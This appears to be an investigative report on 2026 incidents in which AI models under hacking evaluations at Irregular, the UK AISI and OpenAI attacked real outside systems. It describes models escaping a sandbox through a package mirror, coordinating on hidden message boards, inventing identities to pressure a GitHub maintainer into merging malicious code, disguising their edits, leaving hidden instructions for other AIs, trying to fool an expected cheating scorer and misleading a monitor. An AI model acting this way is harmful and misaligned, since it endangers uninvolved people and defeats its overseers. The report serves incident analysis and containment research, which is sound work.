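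In the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), TechSpot accuses Google of keeping the matter quiet "for months". About four months passed between the test and the confirmation, but if Google first heard about the matter from Irregular in late July, it kept quiet for about seven weeks. During that time, three competitors disclosed incidents in the same evaluator's environment, and Google let the public believe that only those three had been affected.

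### Irregular's explanation

A spokesperson for Irregular said in early August that the incidents had involved no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". It is true that the models did not escape a sandbox, since they used an open path to the internet. But this is a weak defence, because an evaluator can find such a path by trying to load a public website from a test machine. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described cutting off the internet as a matter of "basic control measures".

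Irregular's August post deals mainly with the fictional company name. Its engineers normally check that an invented name does not belong to a real company or website. Irregular wrote that they missed the match this time because the real domain "was not widely known". Most runs stayed at the internal addresses given in the prompt, but a handful of models went to the real domain "despite receiving no such instructions". In Anthropic's runs, at least, nobody had told the model to avoid the real domain.

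According to Irregular, incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Anthropic's July figures are consistent with this. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, although Anthropic's total may include tests that Irregular did not build. The low rate helps to explain why nobody came across an attack by reading a sample of transcripts. But with thousands of simulations per release, even one incident in 10,000 could mean a break-in to an outsider's systems every few releases. If other exercises were properly sealed, the rate in the affected ones must also have been higher than Irregular's figure, which is an average across all advanced simulations.

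Irregular compares detecting the incidents to finding a needle in a "highly suspicious haystack". The comparison applies to recognising an attack on the wrong target. But the open connection was there whether or not a model used it, and someone could have found it without reading a transcript.

The company also argues that the incident shows nothing notable about any particular model. The real site lacked several common protections, so most frontier models could have broken into it. That may be true of their hacking ability, but whether a model attacks a site it believes to be real depends on its behaviour, and the developers' accounts of that behaviour differ. Google says Gemini stopped, and Anthropic found recklessness in Opus 4.7. Irregular ran similar exercises on competing models, so it is well placed to compare them. But it says transcripts should be shared only under rules agreed in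 advance, and evidently no such rules existed in July.

### One scenario or several

Irregular wrote that the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario" and that the later disclosures were "not materially separate incidents". Anthropic had written in July that each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario.

Taken literally, Irregular's statement cannot cover all of Anthropic's incidents. The shared name explains why Opus 4.7 attacked a particular company, but not why Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI or why the research model went onto the internet after its target machine had shut down. Those exercises also had an open internet connection. Semafor describes two separate mistakes by Irregular, which left internet access open during its tests and, in one scenario, also used a name that matched a real domain.

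On the most charitable reading, Irregular meant only the name match when it wrote of a single scenario. Its post says that it will focus mainly on that incident, and that "a few" of its customers were involved. OpenAI's case fits this reading, as does at least the first of Google's. But a reader of the post's opening summary would conclude that one faulty exercise accounted for everything, when the open connection affected at least three.

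In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, criticised the ambiguity. He pointed out that a shared root cause does not turn several incidents into one. He also accused Irregular of contradicting itself, because its post later links internet access to many incidents at multiple organisations. This second criticism is weaker, since Irregular could have meant incidents elsewhere, such as those at AISI and in OpenAI's own laboratory.

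How incidents are counted matters most to the organisations that the models attacked. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, has separate entries for Meta's case and that of Anthropic's research model. But Irregular says that "different models" targeted the same real domain, so several developers may have disclosed attacks on one company. If so, that company suffered repeated intrusions by competing developers' models and would struggle to work out which model caused which damage. Irregular's list of what the models did there ends with access to a production database. Opus 4.7 also deleted a user account, and Muse Spark 1.1 changed the database of the site it attacked, which may or may not have been the same site.

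Irregular could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing a list of the affected runs, with the exercise, the developer and an anonymous label for each organisation reached. The list would show how many exercises had an open connection and how many organisations the models attacked.

### Misconfiguration, misunderstanding or choice

The companies also describe the cause differently. OpenAI and Meta blamed a misconfiguration. In July Anthropic wrote of a misunderstanding with its partner, and in September of a misconfiguration. Irregular said internet access was "unintentionally made available", but in the same post defended controlled internet access as "at times critical" for realistic tests. Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve*, based partly on an interview with Nevo, instead presents deliberately enabled access as the source of the vulnerability.

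As with Anthropic's tests, the blame depends on whether Irregular had promised a sealed environment, and the available evidence suggests that it had. OpenAI, like Anthropic, believed that the environment was isolated, and both companies' models were told so in their prompts. Irregular has said that Gemini was not supposed to have internet access either. One customer could have misread the setup, but three are less likely to have done so independently. Lahav's later explanation also supports this view. According to EconoTimes, which cites Bloomberg, he said at a conference in London on 3 November that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that Irregular had corrected the problem the same day.

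Some doubt remains, because Irregular also promised a clearer process for agreeing each exercise's setup with its customers, to "prevent future misunderstandings". This suggests that there had been a misunderstanding, but there could also have been a setup error. Irregular may have offered exercises with and without internet access, set one up wrongly, and had no document in which the customer could have seen the difference.

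The setup documents that Irregular gave its customers and the change history of the network settings would decide the question. The documents would show what Irregular had promised, and the change history would show whether anyone had opened the connection on purpose. SC Media's columnist argues that every evaluation should leave a record of which version ran, with what configuration, who approved it and what changed. The columnist would judge an evaluator by whether it can tell a customer, months later, which runs used a faulty setup. Anthropic has not said that METR's investigation will have access to Irregular's records.

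The explanation for the company name has a similar gap. Irregular attributes the match to human oversight and the domain's obscurity, and lists among its lessons that someone may register a matching domain after an exercise has been designed. Woodward objects that these are different causes and that only one can have been decisive. Oversight and obscurity could easily go together, since an obscure site is easier to miss. The domain's registration date would show whether it already existed when Irregular designed the exercise. If it did, checking names again before each run would have helped only if the new check was better than the first.

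### What Irregular would not say

In early August, after Meta's announcement, a journalist asked Irregular whether the three developers named so far were the only customers affected, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and that the company could not "go into further details". The spokesperson said there were "no current open issues" but would not say whether "issues" meant faulty settings or undisclosed break-ins.

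Google's confirmation in September makes this reply look worse. Irregular says it had told every affected developer in late July, so it must have known about Google when the journalist asked. It may have declined to answer because it owed Google confidentiality, which would be understandable. The continuing investigation was at best part of the reason.

The August post has the same problem. Irregular wrote in its summary that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google did not comment publicly until September. Further down, Irregular mentioned only "some of the relevant parties", which was more accurate.

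Other critics found the post evasive. It gave no total number of incidents, and Woodward noted that it gave no dates and named nobody responsible for the repairs. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he told The Record. CyberScoop noted that it was unsigned. Justin Elze, chief technology officer of the security consultancy TrustedSec, thought Irregular should have solved its monitoring problem before selling tests. Irregular wrote in the post that the affected third parties had been notified, so The Record seems to have been mistaken when it reported that the company had not said whether they were.

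The Record contrasted Irregular with AISI, which had published how many incidents it had, what happened in them, which models were involved and when it detected them. AISI was also testing other companies' models, so the confidentiality of those models does not alone rule out such a report. But AISI is a government institute, while Irregular depends on fees from the companies it would have to expose. Irregular therefore has a commercial reason to let each customer, including Google, which decided to say nothing, choose what the public learns.

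Irregular's log review also seems to have been incomplete. The company wrote in August that it had reviewed "all relevant logs", yet Anthropic had to find the January break-in on its own. Irregular had either missed the break-in or found it and not told Anthropic soon enough to make that search unnecessary.

### Few evaluators and short deadlines

eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* calls the incidents a supply-chain problem, meaning that a fault at one supplier spreads to all its customers. The sharing helped in one respect. Once Anthropic had found the fault, Irregular could repair it for everyone and warn the other developers within days. With four separate evaluators, Anthropic's discovery would have told Google nothing about its own tests in May. But the developers had chosen outside testing partly to get an independent view, and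 four competitors who rely on the same company's setup do not have four independent checks on whether it is safe.

These developers have few alternatives to Irregular. According to CNBC, as cited by Globes, it is one of a small number of organisations that can run advanced hacking tests on AI models, along with METR and Apollo Research. Government institutes do similar work, but one of them, AISI, had its own containment failure in July. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the non-profit Palisade Research, told The Indian Express that companies like Irregular were necessary, but that both they and government regulators needed better safeguards.

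The work is also rushed, and Lahav cited time pressure in November as part of the explanation for the error. Some of the runs in which Claude broke into real systems lasted up to 34 hours, out of the 48 to 72 that Irregular usually has for all its tests. That leaves little time to read transcripts before the developer expects results. Irregular has not said who sets the deadline, but developers decide when to release their models and could allow more time.

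Time pressure is a better explanation for a mistake in a single test than for one that lasted months. The earliest known break-in was in January, Google's was in May and Meta's was in early July. Irregular and its customers could have checked the connection many times between tests, when they had no deadline.

Irregular's customers do not appear to have left. OpenAI announced in August that it would continue the partnership, and Anthropic said it was still working with Irregular. Google worked with the company on changes to its testing. Nevo told Calcalist that Irregular continued to work "with all the companies", but he was talking about investigating the incidents, so Meta may have stopped commissioning new tests. A developer with few other evaluators to choose from can more realistically put pressure on one by setting conditions, as Anthropic has since done for its partners, than by leaving.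 This works only if the developer is prepared to delay a release when an evaluator fails to meet the conditions.

By 7 August, Irregular had cut off internet access for all the models it tests and did not plan to restore it until it had a new containment process, according to Semafor's unnamed source. By Irregular's own argument, this made some of its tests less realistic. It is not publicly known whether developers accepted the results of those tests as sufficient for release decisions.

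Irregular had promised a white paper on running such tests safely, and OpenAI said it would contribute. On 3 November Irregular still had no publication date for it. Irregular's August position paper, on the uneven abilities of current models, is a different document. The two further cases that became public after August, Google's case and Anthropic's fourth, both took place before Irregular closed the connection.

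## The UK AI Security Institute's test with open internet access, July 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) connected its test machines to the internet on purpose, as it normally did in hacking tests, whereas Irregular had left its machines connected by mistake. In late July 2026, two models used AISI's connection to act against people and organisations outside the test. Unlike Irregular, AISI is part of a government. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) describes it as a watchdog within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, a week after discovering it.

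### How AISI set up the test

AISI wanted to compare a new cyber range with one it already had. It tested seven models on the two ranges in 122 runs, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 35, and the other five models together for 44.

The developers' classifiers were off. AISI allowed internet access so the agents could download tools, and because a capable human attacker would have it. AISI says it had been common practice to evaluate advanced models with classifiers off and internet access allowed.

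Each agent worked in a virtual machine that isolated it from AISI's other systems, and none of the agents tried to break out. AISI had already done a good deal of work on the risk of escape. According to its blog, it published a benchmark in March that measures whether agents can escape from containers, and reported in April that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out which organisation was running it. Neither the isolation nor this earlier work protected outsiders from an agent with open internet access.

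### Nineteen actions in ten runs

AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions on the live internet, all between 25 and 28 July. They came from ten runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine affected Mythos 5 runs, and the tenth was a GPT-5.6 Sol run.

| Model | Runs | Affected runs | Share of runs affected | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
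| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 |

Mythos 5 attacked strangers in nine of 43 hacking test runs, about a fifth, but its true rate could differ substantially. Even if the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 11% to 35%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the interval is from under 1% to about 15%. The five other models had about nine runs each, which is too few to conclude that they would never attack strangers.

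The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these. According to OpenAI, one of the two actions in GPT-5.6 Sol's run also involved an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. A single early run could therefore have raised the count for several later ones.

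The count of 19 actions is an even less useful measure than the count of ten runs. AISI says the actions fell into a few connected behaviours and came mainly from one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent. Conditions also varied, because the runs used two ranges and some had a faulty prompt. AISI warns that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

### The open-source project and its maintainer

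The most serious case was an attempt at a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people install. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) describes how Mythos 5 first tried and failed to get the flag by other means. The model then submitted a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub.

Such a project has maintainers, who review proposed changes and decide which to accept. The agent researched them, invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer noticed that the code was malicious and refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

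The agent also sent files and messages to real people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run its code. One member of the public grew suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment built for the purpose. Elsewhere, the agent left hidden instructions for automated AI systems to pick up.

GPT-5.6 Sol did less, and neither of its two actions was necessary to complete the task. In one, it reused the token, tried to get around account restrictions, and registered accounts with outside network services. In the other, it made a server in its test environment reachable from the public internet. The server held attack code meant for a machine in the range, but the setup did not work, and OpenAI reports no evidence that anyone outside contacted the server.

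AISI has found no real-world harm, although some of the actions had a limited effect. It admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant. Those people had not agreed to take part in a test or been warned about it. The maintainer did work that AISI's network controls should have done.

### How AISI found out

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious proposal on GitHub. AISI stopped all related evaluations and cut off internal access to its most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines.

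AISI found the problem itself, and much faster than at Irregular, where one open connection went unnoticed for about six months. But the out-of-scope activity had begun as early as 25 July, and the alarm depended on the agent's choice to use Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Without those restrictions, the same attack might have looked like ordinary web traffic, and the maintainer could have been the first person to notice.

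AISI then searched all 122 runs using automated scans and expert review. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users the agents had contacted. OpenAI learned that its model was involved on 3 August, six days after the alert and one day before AISI's public disclosure.

AISI's disclosure is hard to reconcile with the idea that the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' products, a possibility that some commentators raised, according to the legal news service Out-Law. A government institute published the disclosure, most of it reflects badly on Anthropic's model, and much of the rest concerns AISI's own mistakes.

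### AISI's explanation

AISI thinks the agents' deception was a by-product of their persistence in trying to solve the range. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone. AISI also lists conditions that made the deception more likely or let it go on for longer.

The task was hard, and in a number of runs AISI accidentally made it harder with a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going out of scope. AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. Anthropic's experience at Irregular supports this, since two of its models looked elsewhere after their targets became unreachable. But in some of AISI's runs, the agent had the instructions it needed for the intended solution and still acted out of scope. A correct prompt would probably have reduced the number of incidents without preventing all of them.

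AISI had also given the agents internet access without saying what it was for or what rules applied. OpenAI reports that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. A human security tester would assume that anything not listed as a target was forbidden, but a list of forbidden systems can also suggest that anything missing from it is allowed. The agents had to work out for themselves that they could download a tool but not open an account under a false name. AISI says it had not been clear before that models with alignment training, which teaches them to behave as intended, needed such instructions.

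General security monitoring, which was not designed for this evaluation, caught the Tor traffic. It could raise an alarm after data had left but could not identify out-of-scope actions and block them.

The remaining cause, and the hardest to excuse, is that AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and, in its own words, "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Two events on 21 July, four days before the test began, gave it good reason to do so. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, and AISI published results showing that every model it had tested sometimes cheated in hacking evaluations, which it defined as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to reach the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 12.6% of cases, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

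An agent that cheats while it has an open internet connection can harm outsiders, but AISI may have thought of cheating mainly as a threat to the accuracy of its scores. By its own account, AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except its cyber ranges, where it had told the agents to carry out attacks.

### Whether the model should have known better

Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was most surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access at all. He found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given the open access and the disabled classifiers. On this view, an evaluator has to both state the scope of a test and enforce it, and has little cause to complain if a model exceeds a scope that was not enforced.

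As Willison says, the open internet and disabled classifiers made the attacks possible. But both conditions were present in all 122 runs, and AISI found no out-of-scope action in 112 of them. The setup alone cannot explain why Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the other ten. The security writer Bruce Schneier classes the incident as "genie behavior" (in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, 2026), which suggests granting a wish without regard for what the wisher wanted. His term puts more emphasis on how the models pursue a goal than on the test setup.

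AISI and Anthropic each published a study of Mythos 5's behaviour on 23 October. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, built simulated copies of AISI's test. They gave the model a summary of its actions so far, then either let it carry on or asked whether carrying on would cause harm. They also edited the summary to say clearly that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not lower the rate of attacks, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

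One obvious objection to these experiments is that the people in AISI's copies really were simulated, so a model that said so was correct. Järviniemi and colleagues answer that the model's reasons were invalid even when its conclusion was true. The Indian Express also reports that Mythos 5 gave bad reasons for believing that a target was simulated but never for believing that one was real. A model that was merely confused should make some mistakes of both kinds. AISI calls this one-sided pattern motivated reasoning, and it closely resembles the biased reasoning that Anthropic had found in the PyPI incident.

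In Anthropic's own study, researchers restarted several models from the same point in the original transcript. According to Kumari, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of replays, while the rates for three other models ranged from 0% to 13%. This is better evidence than the original run counts because every model faced the same situation. However, Mythos 5's own choices had led to that starting point, so 83% is not the chance that a fresh run would end in an attack. Järviniemi and colleagues also found similar though less prominent behaviour in models from other developers.

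Mythos 5 could identify the harm when asked, so it should have acted differently, and Anthropic has a reason to change the model. This does not excuse AISI for relying on the model's judgement, because an evaluator cannot know in advance how a new model will behave with its filters removed. AISI (2026) now accepts this, writing that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

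Stating the scope more clearly would have helped, but probably not enough. In Anthropic's replays of the PyPI incident, reminders of the scope lost much of their effect within a few turns, but a network rule that blocks the creation of GitHub accounts works equally well at any point in the run.

The Indian Express reports that Anthropic has said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but those systems were not monitoring AISI's test. Mythos 5's written reasoning had also misled one of Anthropic's older monitors in the PyPI run. Järviniemi and colleagues warn of the same problem, so Anthropic's claim needs to be tested on transcripts like AISI's.

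### Responsibility for a connection left open by choice

In the Irregular case, responsibility depends largely on who promised a sealed environment and who should have checked it. AISI had no misunderstanding with anyone about internet access. It knew the connection was open, so a check before the run would have confirmed that everything was working as planned. AISI therefore has to justify the plan itself, which exposed strangers to a risk in exchange for a more realistic test.

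Open internet access had a real but fairly small benefit, since a package mirror or a narrow allowlist could have supplied most of the tools. Imitating a human attacker is a better reason for wider access, but such access also lets a model deceive real people, which AISI had never intended to test on the public. AISI therefore allowed far more access than its test required. Whether a government tester would have to pay for any damage is a separate legal question.

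The developers also had some control, because they supplied the models and allowed AISI to disable the classifiers. They could have insisted on a restricted network in return. Anthropic says open internet access was standard for AISI's cyber tests at the time. After the incident, OpenAI announced that it would review how it assesses requests for internet access or reduced safeguards. It would be sensible to assess the two requests together, since each makes the other more dangerous.

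Anthropic may also have had a chance to warn AISI. By 24 July, it had found the malicious package that Mythos 5 had published on PyPI. AISI began its test the next day, using the same model with open internet access. AISI's August post does not mention a warning. If Anthropic didn't give one, it missed the best chance anyone outside AISI had to prevent the incident.

An independent investigator could establish what the organisations told each other that week. AISI said in August that it intended to have METR review the incident and that they were still deciding the scope. As of 26 October, AISI had not listed the review on its blog. METR's agreement with Anthropic is separate, because Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covered the four break-ins in Irregular's environment and left AISI's test for later.

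For now, the detailed evidence comes from the institute that designed the test and the company that trained the model. Both have published findings that embarrass them, which is some reason to trust their accounts. But their October studies focus on why Mythos 5 behaved as it did, and are less likely to establish who at AISI approved the open connection or whether anyone at the developers objected.

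### What AISI has changed

AISI announced in August that it would build fine-grained network controls into its cyber ranges and that staff would have to justify internet access each time. It also promised monitoring that can block an out-of-scope action during a run, and checks that the intended solution to each task works. Its sandboxing guidelines had already recommended fitting the sandbox to the test. On 1 October AISI published an update on its security changes and the work that remained. Anthropic says open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

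In September, AISI tried testing for this behaviour without any outside connection. Before the public release of GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, AISI tested it with Petri, a tool in which other language models simulate the environment. When the model under test submits a command or a web request, another model invents a plausible response. AISI explains in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that nothing reaches a real machine.

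Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs with its classifiers off. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, much as Mythos 5 had done in July. AISI then rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems, but Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on simulated internet targets.

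Unlike the two older models, Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking is an improvement, and a human supervisor could have said no. The 29.2% figure may therefore overstate the danger when someone reads the model's questions. It is more relevant to long unattended runs, which is how most hacking tests work.

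OpenAI's own results suggest the opposite. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, figures quoted in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket. OpenAI also describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor. Socket objects that OpenAI left the independent findings out of its launch announcement, though OpenAI did include them in the more technical system card.

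Both sets of results could be accurate. For GPT-5.6 Sol alone, the figures were 2.9% in AISI's July test, 6.3% in the September simulation, 12.6% in AISI's study of cheating and 48% in OpenAI's test. Each test measured something different under different conditions. A model can stay within a clearly defined target in one test and attack a software project in another where the boundary is less clear. A developer that reports only results from tests with clearly defined targets gives outside evaluators a poor basis for deciding how strong their containment should be.

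The main weakness of full simulation, as AISI acknowledges, is that a model may notice it and behave differently. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model writes that nothing is real. Mythos 5 wrote much the same about people who were real, so evaluators cannot safely dismiss bad behaviour because of such a remark. Simulation also works best for failures that evaluators already know about. AISI based its September scenarios on earlier incidents, and Help Net Security quotes the institute as saying that spotting new kinds of failure remains "an urgent and open technical question".

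AISI still runs cyber ranges with the safeguards off. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) introduces a range called Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers did not plant a way in. Both Astra models solved it. This design makes the test more realistic, but AISI cannot know beforehand that a solution exists within the scope. In July, agents that believed there was no solution within the scope looked for one outside it, so the new network controls matter most in tests of this kind.

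## OpenAI's in-house test and the Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026

In the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI was both the developer and the evaluator: it trained the models, built the sandbox and monitored the alarms. Unlike Irregular and AISI, OpenAI had blocked direct access to the internet, so its models got out by escaping the sandbox. The escape came after two months of smaller failures, several of which OpenAI's staff had noticed.

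### The intended isolation and its weak point

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a flag. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, led the work on it, though early reports often described it as OpenAI's own benchmark. The security firm SecureLayer7 made the same mistake and later corrected it. OpenAI ran the tasks on its own machines with its misuse classifiers off. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model. The research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, did most of the damage.

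Each agent, meaning one copy of a model working on one task, had its own container. OpenAI intended the agents to have no contact with the internet or with each other. They could install software only through Artifactory, a JFrog package mirror that OpenAI hosted inside its research environment.

Thousands of separate containers shared the mirror, which was also connected to the outside, and many used the same credential for it. Isolating the agents from each other and from the internet therefore depended on Artifactory, in which the models found several previously unknown flaws.

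The other barriers stopped at least one escape attempt. On 9 July an agent took control of the virtual machine around its container and tried to reach the internet from there, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent then got out through Artifactory.

### May: an internal team sees forbidden internet access

The first warnings came from training runs. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it required files on Google Drive that the agent could not reach. The agent attacked Artifactory to get online and failed, but the attempt left a file there. Four days later another agent left a note asking for a file it was missing, and others found such notes and added their own. The shared credential let them do this without exploiting a flaw. On 26 May agents used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

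Around that date, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an "internal team" noticed an agent using this improvised message board and also saw forbidden internet access. The team therefore had evidence that the isolation was failing. OpenAI has not said which team it was, whom it told or whether it could have stopped the training. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board in early July.

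Leaving the problem alone also affected the next model. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI began training its highly persistent research model on 11 June with access to Artifactory and to messages that earlier models had left there. OpenAI later found that out-of-scope probing of the computing environment had increased during one of this model's training runs. The training had rewarded this probing in some cases. By the time of the July test, the model had learned to look for workarounds when a task was blocked.

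### 27 June: the alarm works and the run continues

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used another unknown flaw to make themselves administrators of Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

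This is the hardest decision in OpenAI's account to defend. The test did not call for agents to communicate or to move through OpenAI's network, so once the responders had seen them do both, they knew that the agents were outside its scope. That is true even if the responders thought a hacking test was bound to produce hacking and did not know that the agents had administrator access.

It is unclear who had the authority to stop the run. The on-call staff "advised", which suggests that someone else made the decision, perhaps the researchers running the test. OpenAI's plan to prevent a repeat includes clarifying who can pause or terminate such activity, so this probably wasn't clear in June.

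### 5 to 7 July: a repair and a restart

The agents kept working through Artifactory for another week, until their traffic overloaded it late on 4 July. On 5 July responders investigating the outage found an unauthorised account and other evidence that someone had gained administrator control of the service. They took Artifactory offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI also paused some evaluations, so it could stop tests when it considered the problem serious enough.

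Over the next day OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, removed the shared credential, blocked the flaw it had found and reported it to JFrog. Agents still relied on a shared service that had a connection to the outside. On 7 July OpenAI approved the restart of testing. It has not said who gave the approval or what that person knew. Someone who did not know about the message board could have taken the incident for a single software flaw that OpenAI had now fixed.

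The repair held for only a few hours. The first runs that outside investigators later examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and by 00:06 the next day an agent had reached a public website. OpenAI had just seen its models take over this service, so it had much more reason than in May to expect a second unknown flaw.

### 11 to 13 July: Hugging Face stops the intrusion

After the restart, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to work for days. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them on a new message board. On 11 July, agents used a malicious dataset to make Hugging Face's servers reveal internal credentials, and that afternoon they began running their own commands on them. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging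 Face's technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, including their preparations.

Only OpenAI could have ended the runs, but nobody there knew about the attack. At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack. The outside investigators suspect that an external process stopped them but could not identify it. OpenAI may have ended those runs for an unrelated reason, unknowingly interrupting the attack. Hugging Face detected the attack and locked the agents out on 13 July.

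Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that an autonomous agent system had broken in and that it did not know which model was behind the attack. It did not know whom to contact, but it had reported the matter to law enforcement. Its analysis had been harder than expected because commercial models refused to process the attack logs. Their safety filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run itself. OpenAI had turned off filters of this kind for the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

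### 17 to 20 July: OpenAI works out that it was responsible

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents that were by then breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of its own alert later that month.

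On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in response to its own incident. It had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service during its investigation. OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same intrusion, which Hugging Face had ended a week earlier.

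OpenAI made the link public the next day, but its first statement was incomplete. OpenAI (2026) described a "highly isolated environment" and said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The team had discovered the break-in on OpenAI's own network, but OpenAI learned of the connection to the breach from Hugging Face's answer. The statement did not mention that agents had already taken over Artifactory in June. OpenAI disclosed this at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, and the decision of 27 June emerged in the August report, as described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI conceded there that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but it had responded to the June alert by letting the test continue.

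### The parts played by others

JFrog wrote Artifactory, the software that failed, and is responsible for the quality of its code. According to Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, the release notes for a repaired version credit OpenAI with finding eight security flaws, which is a poor record for a widely used product. But Artifactory is a tool for distributing software packages, and OpenAI chose to make it part of the barrier around models it was testing for their ability to find unknown flaws. JFrog also had little chance to help, because OpenAI reported the June flaw on 6 July and the agents were using a different one two days later.

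ExploitGym contributed less directly, by including tasks that may be impossible. It estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Impossible tasks had also preceded out-of-scope actions at Irregular and AISI.

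The benchmark's published paper also helped the agents. Within hours of finding each other, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and submitting it would have earned them full marks. But they concluded from the paper that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, but much of what followed, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to fool it.

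It would be unfair to blame the Berkeley group for much of this. Proving that a flaw is unusable is often difficult, and academic researchers are expected to publish their methods. OpenAI could have removed the tasks that looked impossible, although a test with no unsolved tasks can't show whether a new model has improved. OpenAI also decided how long the agents could keep trying. Some had far larger budgets than its public products allow, and the agents that could reason more were more likely to join the message board.

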